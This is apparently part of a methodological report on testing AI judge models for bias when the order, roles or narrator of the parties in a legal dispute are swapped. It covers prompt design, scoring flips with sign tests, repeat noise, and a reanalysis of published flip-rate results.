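| 4 | Parties: Alder Foods (defendant) and Birch Glass (plaintiff). Claim: payment of $30,000. File submitted by Alder Foods. |
| 5 | Parties: Birch Glass (defendant) and Alder Foods (plaintiff). Claim: declaration that no money is due. File submitted by Birch Glass. |
| 6 | Parties: Birch Glass (defendant) and Alder Foods (plaintiff). Claim: declaration that no money is due. File submitted by Alder Foods. |
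| 7 | Parties: Alder Foods (plaintiff) and Birch Glass (defendant). Claim: declaration that no money is due. File submitted by Birch Glass. |
| 8 | Parties: Alder Foods (plaintiff) and Birch Glass (defendant). Claim: declaration that no money is due. File submitted by Alder Foods. |

The headers read stiffly because a more natural sentence, like "Birch Glass is suing Alder Foods," always puts the plaintiff first, so reversing the roles would also reverse the order of the names.

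Each prompt has a header, followed by the dated facts, the legal question, the two parties' accounts, and a closing question asking which party should win. The party listed first in the header also comes first in the accounts and in the closing question. Everything else is worded identically in all eight prompts.

The line "File submitted by" is a mild form of narrator reversal. Like the labels "my side" and "their side" in Christian and Mazor's prompts, it shows who is asking and leaves both accounts untouched. The stronger form retells the whole dispute from the other party's point of view. That is closer to what happens when a company writes up its own dispute, but it changes many sentences at once, so it needs much more checking.

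Versions 1 and 5 differ only in role, versions 1 and 3 only in order, and versions 1 and 2 only in narrator. Each feature has four such matched pairs, which makes twelve in all. A judge model with one overriding habit would leave a recognisable pattern:

| The judge model always sides with | Versions in which it names Birch | Versions in which it names Alder |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
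| The party listed first | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| The party that submitted the file | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| The seller | All eight | None |

A careless tester would probably write only versions 1 and 7, which reverse role and order together and so can't separate their effects. Even if the same party wins both, the model may have two faults that cancel out. Suppose a judge model slightly prefers plaintiffs and, to the same degree, prefers whichever party comes second. In version 1 the first preference helps Birch and the second helps Alder, and in version 7 this is reversed, so the preferences cancel out in both. In version 3 both preferences would favour Birch, and in version 5 both would favour Alder.

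Crossing also fixes a weakness in Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, where the party that won the real case was always the first party. They point out that a model that keeps choosing the first party might be biased towards that position or might just agree with the court. In the crossed design, each party comes first in four of the eight versions. A tester who can run only one version of each dispute should at least toss a coin to decide who goes first.

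Each crossed feature doubles the number of prompts. Christian and Mazor crossed two, so their 60 disputes became 60 × 2 × 2 = 240 prompts. Adding role would make 480, before any repeats to measure noise, and also crossing the identity exchange would make 960. Running the identity exchange on version 1 alone is reasonable and adds only 60 prompts. If even 480 is too many, leaving one feature untested is better than reversing two together.

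### Asking for the same kind of answer

Christian and Mazor asked their models to answer "You" or "Them", where "You" meant the user. When they hid which party was the user, they replaced these answers with two random letters, such as D and Q. The two set-ups therefore differ in their answer words as well as in whether the model is told which party is the user.

In the first set-up, "You" always stands for the user and is always the first of the two choices, so a model that merely favours the word "You" or the first choice would appear to side with the user. Christian and Mazor reversed the order of the accounts but not the order of these answers, and it is unclear how much that contributed to their results. In the jar dispute, the last line should be "Alder Foods" or "Birch Glass" in every version.

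### Checking the pairs

A computer can do the first check. It removes the header from each of the eight prompts, puts the accounts and the names in the closing question into a standard order, and compares what is left. The eight results should be identical.

Without this check, prompts meant to match can differ in unintended ways. Christian and Mazor examined 9,450 prompts that Tamkin and colleagues had generated with a language model to test for discrimination. Prompts that were supposed to differ only in a person's race should have been identical once the word for race was removed, but in 91% of the groups they were not. The same 60-year-old military recruit was described as "young", "older" or "elderly" depending on race and gender, and one scenario called a job applicant "the defendant". To avoid such errors, Christian and Mazor wrote each scenario once, as a template with blanks for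 a program to fill in. One person can read 70 templates in under two hours but is unlikely to read 9,450 prompts carefully.

Templates don't help with a full retelling, so human readers need to check it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 rewritten dilemmas by answering five yes-or-no questions about each. The questions covered whether the central conflict was intact, whether anything had changed that shouldn't have, and whether the text still read naturally. The reviewers found the conflict intact in every rewrite, and 94% of the rewrites passed all five checks.

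Six faulty rewrites in a sample of 100 is a good result, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. If a test finds flips in 8% of its pairs, bad rewriting could have caused a large share of them. With only 60 legal disputes, a lawyer can read every pair instead of a sample.

The model that writes the versions should not also judge them. Models may favour text that resembles their own, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rewriting and four other models for the judging. It also helps if the same writer produces both versions from the list of facts. If a person writes Birch's version and a model rewrites it for Alder, the prose style changes along with the narrator.

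A blind reader can catch differences that the other checks miss. The reader sees both retellings in random order, with the headers hidden, and says which was written first. Guessing alone would be right about half the time. Over 40 pairs, a score of 27 or more would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, so it would suggest that the second versions share some feature, perhaps a stilted phrase or an afterthought at the end. That feature may also be affecting the judge model's rulings.

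Some pairs should differ only in ways that don't matter, to show how often trivial edits change the winner. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 300 such control pairs, which differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and found that about 5% of decisions changed. They also substituted random words, matching the real swap in length and location. One of their synonym pairs is "significant" and "substantial", but "substantial performance" is a technical term in contract law, so replacing the adjective could change the meaning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed irrelevant details such as the weather or the time of day. In the jar dispute, it would be safe to change the weather but not the dates.

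### Facts that should change the winner

A judge model can pass every reversal by ignoring the dispute. In Purushothama and colleagues' experiment, three of the 15 models gave the same answer to all 138 insurance claims when asked the basic question, and three more did so for at least 127. They were small models, but they would have scored very well on a test that measured only consistency.

The identity exchange detects a model that always outputs "Birch Glass", but not one that always rules for the seller. A model that favours the seller also passes the role, order and narrator reversals, because Birch is the seller in all eight versions.

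Only a change in the facts will expose that model. The tester adds a decisive new event to the dated list, where both sides accept it, and not to one party's account, where the model could dismiss it as advocacy. For example:

- 22 May: Both companies sign an amendment moving the delivery date to 15 June.

The jars arrived on 10 June, so Birch should now win all eight versions. Another set of prompts has a different event in its place:

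- 22 May: Alder writes that the date is still 1 June and that the buyer's email did not change it. Birch replies that it agrees.

Alder should now win all eight versions. The tester needs both controls, because a model that always favours sellers would pass the first by accident. Together they add 16 prompts per dispute, or four if the tester runs them only on versions 1 and 8, which differ in all three features.

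The new fact in each control has to settle the dispute. "Alder had accepted late deliveries from Birch twice before" makes Birch's case stronger, but a careful judge could still rule for Alder, so a model that doesn't change its ruling has not clearly failed. A lawyer who hasn't seen the original dispute should read each control, and if they hesitate to name the winner, the control needs a stronger fact.

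## Scoring the reversals: flips, one-sided lean and chance

Once the judge model has ruled on every version, the tester has two winners for each matched pair, and some pairs will have flipped. The tester then has to work out whether the flips favour one slot and how many would have happened without any reversal.

### Counting flips and wins

For an order reversal run on *n* disputes, let *a* be the number of pairs in which the first-listed party wins both times (Birch wins when Birch is listed first, and Alder wins when Alder is). Let *b* be the number in which the second-listed party wins both times. Every flip is one or the other, so the flip rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n*.

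The *n* pairs contain 2*n* rulings. The first-listed party wins one ruling in each pair that doesn't flip, both in each pair counted in *a*, and neither in each pair counted in *b*. It therefore wins (*n* − *a* − *b*) + 2*a* = *n* + *a* − *b* rulings, which is a share of 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/(2*n*).

Only the difference between *a* and *b* affects that share, so flips in opposite directions cancel. With 100 pairs, *a* = 20 and *b* = 20, the first-listed party wins half the rulings even though 40% of the pairs flipped. Suttle and Lillis found a similar pattern in one small model, which gave the first party 51% of its wins but changed the winner in 58% of pairs.

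Researchers who use AI models to compare chatbot answers have reported flips and one-sided lean separately since at least 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists how often each judge was consistent, favored the first answer, favored the second, or made an error. Other papers use different names for these measures. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) uses "conflict rate" for the flip rate, "position consistency" for the share of pairs that don't flip, and "preference fairness" for the measure of lean.

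The same formulas work for role reversal if *a* counts the pairs in which the plaintiff wins both times, and for narrator reversal if *a* counts those in which the narrator wins both times. For an identity exchange, *a* counts the pairs in which one name wins both times, and *b* counts those in which the other name does.

### Is the lean real?

Suppose 100 invented pairs give *a* = 5 and *b* = 15.

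| What happened in the pair | Pairs | Wins for the first-listed party | Wins for the second-listed party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same party won both times | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The first-listed party won both times | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| The second-listed party won both times | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 110 |

The flip rate is 20% and the first-listed party's share is 45%. To judge whether the lean could be due to chance, the tester calculates a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the model has no lean.

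Without a lean, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, which is the assumption behind the sign test. The chance that 5 or fewer of 20 flips go a given way is about 0.021, and doubling it to allow for a lean in either direction gives *p* ≈ 0.04. Many papers call this sign test the exact McNemar test.

A tester who instead treats the 200 rulings as separate coin tosses, and asks how surprising 90 wins would be, gets *p* ≈ 0.18, so the lean looks like luck. But the 80 pairs that didn't flip had to give each slot exactly 80 wins, so they couldn't add any chance variation to the total. Treating them as coin tosses overstates the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from 100 wins. It gives √(200/4) ≈ 7.1, when the true figure with 20 flips is √20 ≈ 4.5. A shortfall of ten wins is fairly unusual with a standard deviation of 4.5, though it would be unremarkable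 with one of 7.1.

This matters for published results. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large thinking budget, Suttle and Lillis report that the first party won 43.5% of rulings, with a binomial *p* of 0.057, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold. Their rounded figures fit 116 pairs, of which 3 flipped towards the first party and 18 towards the second. A sign test on 3 against 18 gives *p* ≈ 0.0015. (That is too optimistic for another reason, which is that the 116 pairs come from only 15 disputes.)

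If more than half the pairs flip, the error goes the other way and the binomial test exaggerates the evidence for a lean.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

Suppose a judge model names Birch with probability *p* each time it reads a prompt, and that the reversal makes no difference. Two runs disagree if the first names Birch and the second Alder, or the first names Alder and the second Birch. Each of these outcomes has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected flip rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9, the model will seem to flip in 18% of pairs on average, even though it is not biased.

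The reversal may also have a real effect. Let *p* be the probability that Birch wins when listed first, and *q* the probability that it wins when listed second. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out what happens to the flip rate for AI agents that make clinical decisions, and the algebra is the same for rulings:

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

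The expected flip rate is the average repeat noise of the two versions plus the square of the order effect, so a small effect barely raises the flip rate. If Birch's chance of winning drops from 0.9 to 0.8 when it moves to second place, the repeat noise is 18% in one version and 32% in the other. The average is 25%, and the order effect adds only one percentage point. A flip rate no higher than the noise therefore doesn't show that order has no effect on the rulings.

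The direction of the flips is much more informative. In this example, the first-listed party wins both times with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the second-listed party does so with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The difference of 0.10 is the full size of the effect. In general, (*a* − *b*)/*n* estimates the average of *p* − *q*, and noise alone adds equally to *a* and *b*.

Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the sign test is valid with only one run per version, provided the disputes are independent. But it can miss effects that cancel out, for example when a model favours the first-listed party in sales cases and the second-listed party in loan cases.

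One run per version is too few for almost everything else. It can't show how much of the flip rate is noise, and it reveals very little about any single dispute. If the model names Birch in both versions of the jar case, it might always name Birch, or it might do so with probability *p* = 0.9 in each version, which gives an 82% chance that the two rulings match.

To measure the noise, the tester sends the identical text of each version *R* times. If *k* of the runs name Birch, *k*(*R* − *k*) of the *R*(*R* − 1)/2 possible pairs of runs disagree. Nine Birch rulings in ten runs give a disagreement rate of 9 × 1/45 = 20%. Putting *k*/*R* = 0.9 into 2*p*(1 − *p*) would give 18%, which is slightly too low on average because the formula also compares each run with itself. The tester averages the disagreement rate over all disputes and both versions. Both are needed because measuring only the base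 version in the example above would put the noise at 18%, and the tester would attribute eight points to the reversal instead of one.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, recommends at least five runs. Each run must generate its own answer. If the provider stores an answer and reuses it when the same prompt is repeated, the model will look steadier than it is. Ayyagari suggests adding a meaningless string to each prompt to prevent this.

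Suttle and Lillis measured noise differently, by asking each model to decide without any arguments and recording how often it gave its most common answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 92% of the time, and reversing the order changed 11% of its rulings. If 8% of runs depart from the usual answer, two runs will disagree between 8% and 15% of the time, depending on how unevenly the departures are spread over the disputes. The 11% falls within that range, so the reversal may have had no effect on this model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 97% of the time but flipped in 18% of pairs, which noise of this size can't explain. A prompt without arguments may also be more or less noisy than one with them, so repeating the full prompt is a better way to measure noise.

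### Recent measurements of repeat noise

Models that run on a provider's servers often give different answers to the same prompt even with the temperature set to zero, which should make answers repeatable because the model always picks the most likely next word.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero. Rerunning the standard set-up changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by about one point. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled. Outcomes changed more often in close comparisons, at a rate of 43% where another run had found an exact tie and about 5% where it had found a clear winner. A tester should therefore expect more noise from hard cases than from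 ordinary disputes.

Yorke also tested a prompt that asked for a verdict without reasoning. Noise fell to 5.6%, but the model called many more ties, so the lower noise doesn't necessarily mean that it judged better.

Ayyagari ran four AI judges ten times each at temperature zero. Pairs of runs disagreed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate, and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest. Bellibatlu and colleagues found rates of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models making clinical decisions, mostly at default settings. One model's rate was 2.2% when deciding whether to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9% when deciding whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria.

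Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each and reported an average "flip rate" of 13.6%. This is the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict on the same question. The share of pairs of runs that disagree with each other must be between 14% and 24%. The order of the answers varied randomly between runs, and GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions (*p* = 0.024), so some of the 13.6% is probably an order effect and not noise.

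The best evidence for legal disputes is older. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put each of their 500 questions to three models, 20 times per model, at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners across runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the answers weighted the arguments.

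Those percentages count a question as unstable even if only one of its 20 runs differed. The share of pairs of runs that disagree is 10% when one run differs and 53% when the runs split 10–10. The repeat noise must have been between 1% and 6% for Claude 3.5, 4% and 23% for GPT-4o, and 5% and 27% for Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are probably nearer the bottom of their ranges, because only a few runs differed on most of their unstable questions.

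One dispute with *p* = 0.9 shows how far apart the three ways of counting are.

| Measure | Used by | Expected value at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that differ from the majority | Yagubyan | About 10% |
| Share of pairs of runs that disagree | Ayyagari, Bellibatlu and colleagues, Yorke | 18% |
| Chance of any disagreement in 20 runs | Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | 88% |

Only the middle one is comparable with a flip rate.

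Newer models have since replaced most of these judges, and the figures vary too much to borrow one anyway. A low figure also doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly on reruns (0.992) but was still among the most position-biased judges, because it kept choosing the same slot.

### Sums of money and shared fault

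Courts often award part of what a party asks for. A judge model might give Birch $30,000 when Birch comes first and $22,000 when Alder comes first. Birch wins both times, so the flip rate doesn't capture the $8,000 difference.

The tester should record the net amount Alder has to pay Birch in each version, then subtract the amount when Alder is first from the amount when Birch is first. A positive difference favours the first-listed party. Dividing each difference by the sum in dispute keeps large cases from dominating the average. The average difference measures the lean, and the average *absolute* difference measures how much awards move in either direction. Repeat noise is the average absolute difference between repeated runs of the same version.

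Averaging the squared differences also helps, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) does for graded judgments. If ten awards each change by $1,000, the average absolute difference is $1,000. If one award changes by $10,000 and the other nine don't change, which is worse for a litigant, the average absolute difference is still $1,000, but the average squared difference is ten times as large as in the first case.

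In a role reversal, Birch has to counterclaim in the second version, or there is no sum to compare.

If the judge model divides the fault, the tester can score Birch's percentage in the same way. But where the law cuts off recovery at a certain level of fault, a two-point shift from 49% to 51% could also change the winner, so it makes sense to report both the shift and any change of winner.

### Refusals and unclear answers

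Some runs end without a winner because the model declines to decide, calls a tie or never reaches its last line. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, mostly because the answer hit the length limit. Requiring the model to fill in a fixed verdict field almost eliminated the problem.

Dropping these pairs can hide an effect, for example if the model refuses only when Alder comes first. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) keeps invalid answers as a fourth outcome beside the two candidates and a tie. Ayyagari counts any change as a flip, including a change from a win to a tie, and counts a tie as half a win for each side when calculating shares. Either approach is fine for a legal test if the tester chooses it beforehand and reports how many refusals each version produced.

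A few refusals can decide the result. Suppose that in the invented test, six of the 80 steady pairs had each contained one refusal. The flip rate could then be anything from 20% to 26%. If all six were flips towards the first-listed party, the split would be 11 against 15, with *p* ≈ 0.56. If all six were flips towards the other party, it would be 5 against 21, with *p* ≈ 0.003.

### Reading the model's probabilities

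Some providers report the probability that a model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of one). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using these probabilities to reduce chance variation. If the judge model answers straight away, the probability it gives to "Birch" is *p*, and one call per version is enough to estimate *p* − *q*. This reveals a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 even if Birch wins every time.

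This works badly when the model reasons first. By the last line, its reasoning has settled on a winner, so it will usually give that name a probability close to 1, even if another run might have settled on the other party. Telling the model to skip the reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because that changes how it rules. When Yorke asked for the verdict alone and dropped several other instructions, 41.6% of outcomes differed from those of the standard prompt.

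### How many disputes are enough

The sign test uses only the flips, so the number of flips matters more than the number of pairs. If three-quarters of a model's flips really favour one slot, a tester needs about 30 flips for an 80% chance of reaching *p* < 0.05. At a flip rate of 20%, that takes 150 disputes. With 100 disputes, the chance is about 60%. If the true split is 60–40, the tester needs roughly 200 flips, or 1,000 disputes, for the same 80% chance.

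Finding no significant lean in 30 disputes is therefore very weak evidence that the AI has none. The tester should also use the exact version of McNemar's test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a comparison of two models in which the approximate version gave *p* = 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054.

Repeating the same disputes does not replace testing more of them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Running the dispute over late jars a thousand times averages out the prediction noise but does not reduce the data noise, so the tester still would not know how the model handles other disputes, such as those over leases.

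The same goes for several pairs written from one dispute. The fully crossed design has four order pairs for each dispute, but whatever makes the model favour the second-listed party in one probably affects the others. If a tester counts them as four independent pairs, the *p*-value will be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with the same problem in paraphrases of one question by resampling whole questions. For a party-swap test, this means drawing disputes at random with replacement, keeping each dispute's pairs and repeat runs together, and calculating the flip rate. The tester repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of those rates is the confidence interval.

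For the lean, the tester can calculate (*a* − *b*)/*n* for each dispute and average the results. If the model has no lean, each dispute's figure is as likely to be positive as negative. The tester therefore recalculates the average for every possible combination of signs, and *p* is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. With 15 disputes, as in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, there are 32,768 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. With five disputes there are only 32, so the smallest possible *p* is 2/32 = 0.0625, and the test can't reach 0.05 however many pairs the tester writes for each dispute.

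### Testing many models at once

If 20 judge models have no lean and a tester checks each at the 0.05 level, about one will look biased by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so the threshold for 20 models is 0.0025. The invented result of 5 against 15 has a p-value well above that. Checking all 20 models for role, order and narrator takes 60 tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0008.

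*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the models the tester reports as biased, which suits a first screening. The library applies them to every comparison, including any a tester might prefer to leave out.

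Ranking models by flip rate takes even more data, because the differences between models are usually smaller than the flip rates themselves. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) compared models on 30 cases from each of two legal datasets, with 15 comparisons per dataset. Seven of the 30 comparisons had *p* < 0.05, but only one remained significant after a Bonferroni correction within each dataset.

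## What happens when the other party is listed and heard first

If Birch Glass wins the jar dispute when its name and argument come first, and loses when Alder Foods comes first, no rule about burdens or remedies can excuse the change. Order reversal is therefore the easiest exchange to interpret, and it also has the most direct evidence from real legal disputes. That evidence comes from *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which mainly examines how far a better advocate can sway a judge model. The longer version of the paper adds a smaller test in which the parties trade places.

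### The appeals, the advocates and the rerun

The five American disputes are a random draw from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection of split appeals. The others are the five most recent split decisions from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the five most recent from the Irish Supreme Court.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Suttle and Lillis picked them because they varied in persuasiveness in pilot runs. For each of 15 disputes, each advocate wrote five arguments per side from the facts and the legal question alone, then five more per side after seeing a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. This produced 1,200 arguments. For each trial, a program drew a dispute at random and one argument per side, always from two different advocates. Every judge model got the same prompt.

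The 20 judge set-ups come from ten models, each run with more and with less reasoning. In some cases, the two set-ups use a pair of closely related models instead of the same one. Five of the ten are large (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-32B) and five are small.

Few of the disputes are likely to resemble the one over the jars. The paper doesn't list them, but one party is the Secretary of State for the Home Department, the British minister responsible for immigration and policing. Disputes with that minister normally fall under public law, the law between individuals and the state. The American collection leaves out most ordinary contract cases. So the results below are about hard appeals in general, and a tester interested in sales contracts has to assume they carry over.

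To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials in which GPT-4o argued against GPT-5.1, with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. They chose this pairing because it had the widest gap in persuasiveness. Order should influence a judge model less when one argument is clearly better, so an effect that appears here should also appear when the advocates are more evenly matched.

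Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before the rerun with the parties swapped, so the test used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead and ran it in both orders. For the other models, the rulings in the original order seem to come from the main experiment and those in the swapped order from the later rerun. If a provider changed a model between the two, any resulting difference in its rulings would look like an effect of order.

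When the order of the arguments changes, so does the order of the names, once in the closing question and twice in the instructions for the last line. The second party's name is always the last one the model reads before it answers. If a model favours the second party, the reason may be that its argument came last or that its name did.

Reversing the parties' order changed the winner in 11.2% of pairs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 57.8% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI picked a different winner in 11% to 18% of pairs, DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model in 16% to 26%, and the small models in 22% to 58%.

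More reasoning didn't clearly lower the flip rate. Of the ten comparisons between more and less reasoning, the flip rate was higher with more reasoning in seven, equal in one, and lower in two, a split that could easily be due to chance. One of the two drops was large. GPT-5-nano's flip rate was 31.0% at medium effort, little more than half its rate at minimal effort.

### Which slot gained from the flips

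Suttle and Lillis report the flip rate and the first party's share of wins but not the number of flips in each direction, though these counts can be worked out. For 17 of the 20 set-ups, the flip rates are whole numbers out of 116 and the shares are whole numbers out of 232, which fits 116 pairs with two rulings each. As a check, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* must both be odd or both be even, where *a* is the number of flips favouring the first party and *b* the number favouring the second. This holds in all 17 set-ups.

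The figures for the two Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite set-ups fit totals of 114 and 115 pairs, presumably because some answers had no clear winner. Mistral Small's two figures don't quite fit any single total, so its counts are approximate.

Only the flip rates in the table come directly from the paper. The counts, sign-test values and noise ranges (explained in the next part) are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

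| Judge set-up | Flip rate | Flips to first party | Flips to second party | Sign test *p* | Estimated repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 3 | 18 | 0.0015 | 3–5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, smaller budget | 16.4% | 4 | 15 | 0.019 | 5–9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger budget | 11.2% | 8 | 5 | 0.58 | 8–14.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, smaller budget | 11.2% | 8 | 5 | 0.58 | 11–19.6% |
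| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | 7–13.0% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 13.8% | 11 | 5 | 0.21 | 11–19.6% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24.1% | 22 | 6 | 0.004 | 12–21.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat | 16.4% | 13 | 6 | 0.17 | 8–14.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 25.9% | 4 | 26 | <0.001 | 6–11.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 19.8% | 6 | 17 | 0.035 | 12–21.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 21.6% | 2 | 23 | <0.001 | 11–19.6% |
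| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 23.3% | 3 | 24 | <0.001 | 10–18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 27.2% | 15 | 16 | 1.00 | 15–25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no reasoning | 26.1% | 21 | 9 | 0.043 | 13–22.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 31.0% | 23 | 13 | 0.13 | 14–24.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 35 | 32 | 0.81 | 28–40.3% |
| Magistral Small | 37.9% | 11 | 33 | 0.001 | 29–41.2% |
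| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | about 3 | about 37 | <0.001 | 12–21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 31.0% | 27 | 9 | 0.004 | 14–24.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 28.4% | 24 | 9 | 0.014 | 17–28.2% |

In their text, Suttle and Lillis name eight set-ups with a significant lean, but their table has only seven *p*-values below 0.05. The eighth is Gemini 3 Pro with thinking, which they say favours the first party. The table lists Gemini 3.1 Pro instead, with *p* = 0.743 at both thinking budgets. The sentence may be left over from an earlier draft, but the published figures give no evidence of a lean in Gemini.

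When most pairs don't flip, the sign test is less conservative than the paper's binomial test. It shows a lean in 12 set-ups, the seven in the paper's table plus five more. The clearest of the five is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget. Eight of the 12 lean towards the second party and four towards the first.

With 20 set-ups, some of these results could be false positives. A Bonferroni correction leaves six: Sonnet with the larger budget, both versions of Haiku, Qwen3-32B with thinking, Magistral and Mistral. All six lean towards the second party. Holm's method gives the same six, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek just misses the cutoff.

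Even these *p*-values are too small, because the 116 pairs come from only 15 disputes, or nearly eight pairs per dispute. Sonnet's 18 flips to the second party could in principle come from as few as three disputes. Suttle and Lillis have published their data, so readers can count the flips in each dispute.

The lean toward the party in second place is large enough to matter to a litigant. Moving from second place to first lowers a party's chance of winning by about 13 percentage points with Sonnet on the larger budget, about 18 with Haiku and nearly 30 with Mistral, as measured by (*a* − *b*)/*n*. Lawyers usually put the plaintiff first, so in ordinary use a judge model with this lean would favour defendants. If Haiku decided a dispute as close as these appeals, Birch would have a better chance with its name and argument second, whatever its buyer had written in the email.

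Eight of Gemini's flips favored the party heard first and 5 favored the other, a gain of less than 3 points from going first. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a 3-point loss to a 9-point gain, and allowing for the small number of disputes would widen it. The 11.2% flip rate therefore doesn't prove that order has no effect on this model.

The reversal also separates the effect of position from agreement with the court, which the main experiment could not do. In that experiment, Suttle and Lillis checked each dispute separately for signs that a model consistently preferred one party. Without the real lawyers' arguments, Qwen3-8B with thinking had a significant preference in 11 disputes, and in nine of them it preferred the first party. Since the first party had won the real case, the model might have been agreeing with the court. Suttle and Lillis thought position might play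 a part but preferred the explanation that the model was hard to persuade. In the reversal test each party comes first once, so agreement with the court can't favour either position, yet 27 of the model's 36 flips went to the first party. Position probably explains more of the model's behaviour than Suttle and Lillis thought. Magistral had a significant preference in eight disputes, always for the second party, and it also leaned towards the second party in the reversal test.

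(The paper is inconsistent about the original order. In one place it describes the order of the arguments as random, and in another it has the real winner always in first place. The paired test works either way, because each pair contains both orders.)

### How much would have changed anyway

Suttle and Lillis argue that order substantially affects almost every model, beyond any consistent preference for one slot. They base this on a comparison with how steady each model's rulings were without arguments.

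If a model gives its usual answer in a share *m* of those runs, two runs give different answers at a rate roughly between 1 − *m* and 2*m*(1 − *m*). The last column of the table shows this range.

Five set-ups have flip rates no higher than the top of their ranges: both versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, Qwen3-32B without thinking, and Magistral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget exceeds its range the most, with a flip rate of 18.1%, three times the top of the range.

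A model whose flip count falls inside the range may still flip more often towards one party than the other. Magistral's flips went 33 to 11 towards the second party, and Qwen3-32B's without thinking went 17 to 6 the same way. Only three set-ups show neither this lean nor more flips than noise could explain: the two Gemini 3.1 Pro ones and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning.

The noise also wasn't measured very well. All 20 steadiness figures are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 runs per set-up, or six or seven per dispute. With so few runs, the most common answer looks more dominant than it is. If you toss a fair coin seven times, the side that comes up more often accounts for about 66% of the tosses on average, not 50%. Correcting for this raises both ends of each range by about a sixth. Six more set-ups, including both versions of DeepSeek, then flip no more often than noise could explain.

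A bigger difficulty is that the control prompt contained no arguments, so the ranges are only a rough guide, and a set-up just outside its range shouldn't count as a failure. Rerunning the same 116 prompts in their original order would have taken only 116 more calls per set-up, on top of the 1,200 each had already made.

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning needs separate treatment because it flipped in more than half its pairs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a paper on models that compare chatbot answers, explains that repeat noise alone can't push the expected flip rate above one half. But a judge that ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability *q* has an expected flip rate of *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is always at least one half.

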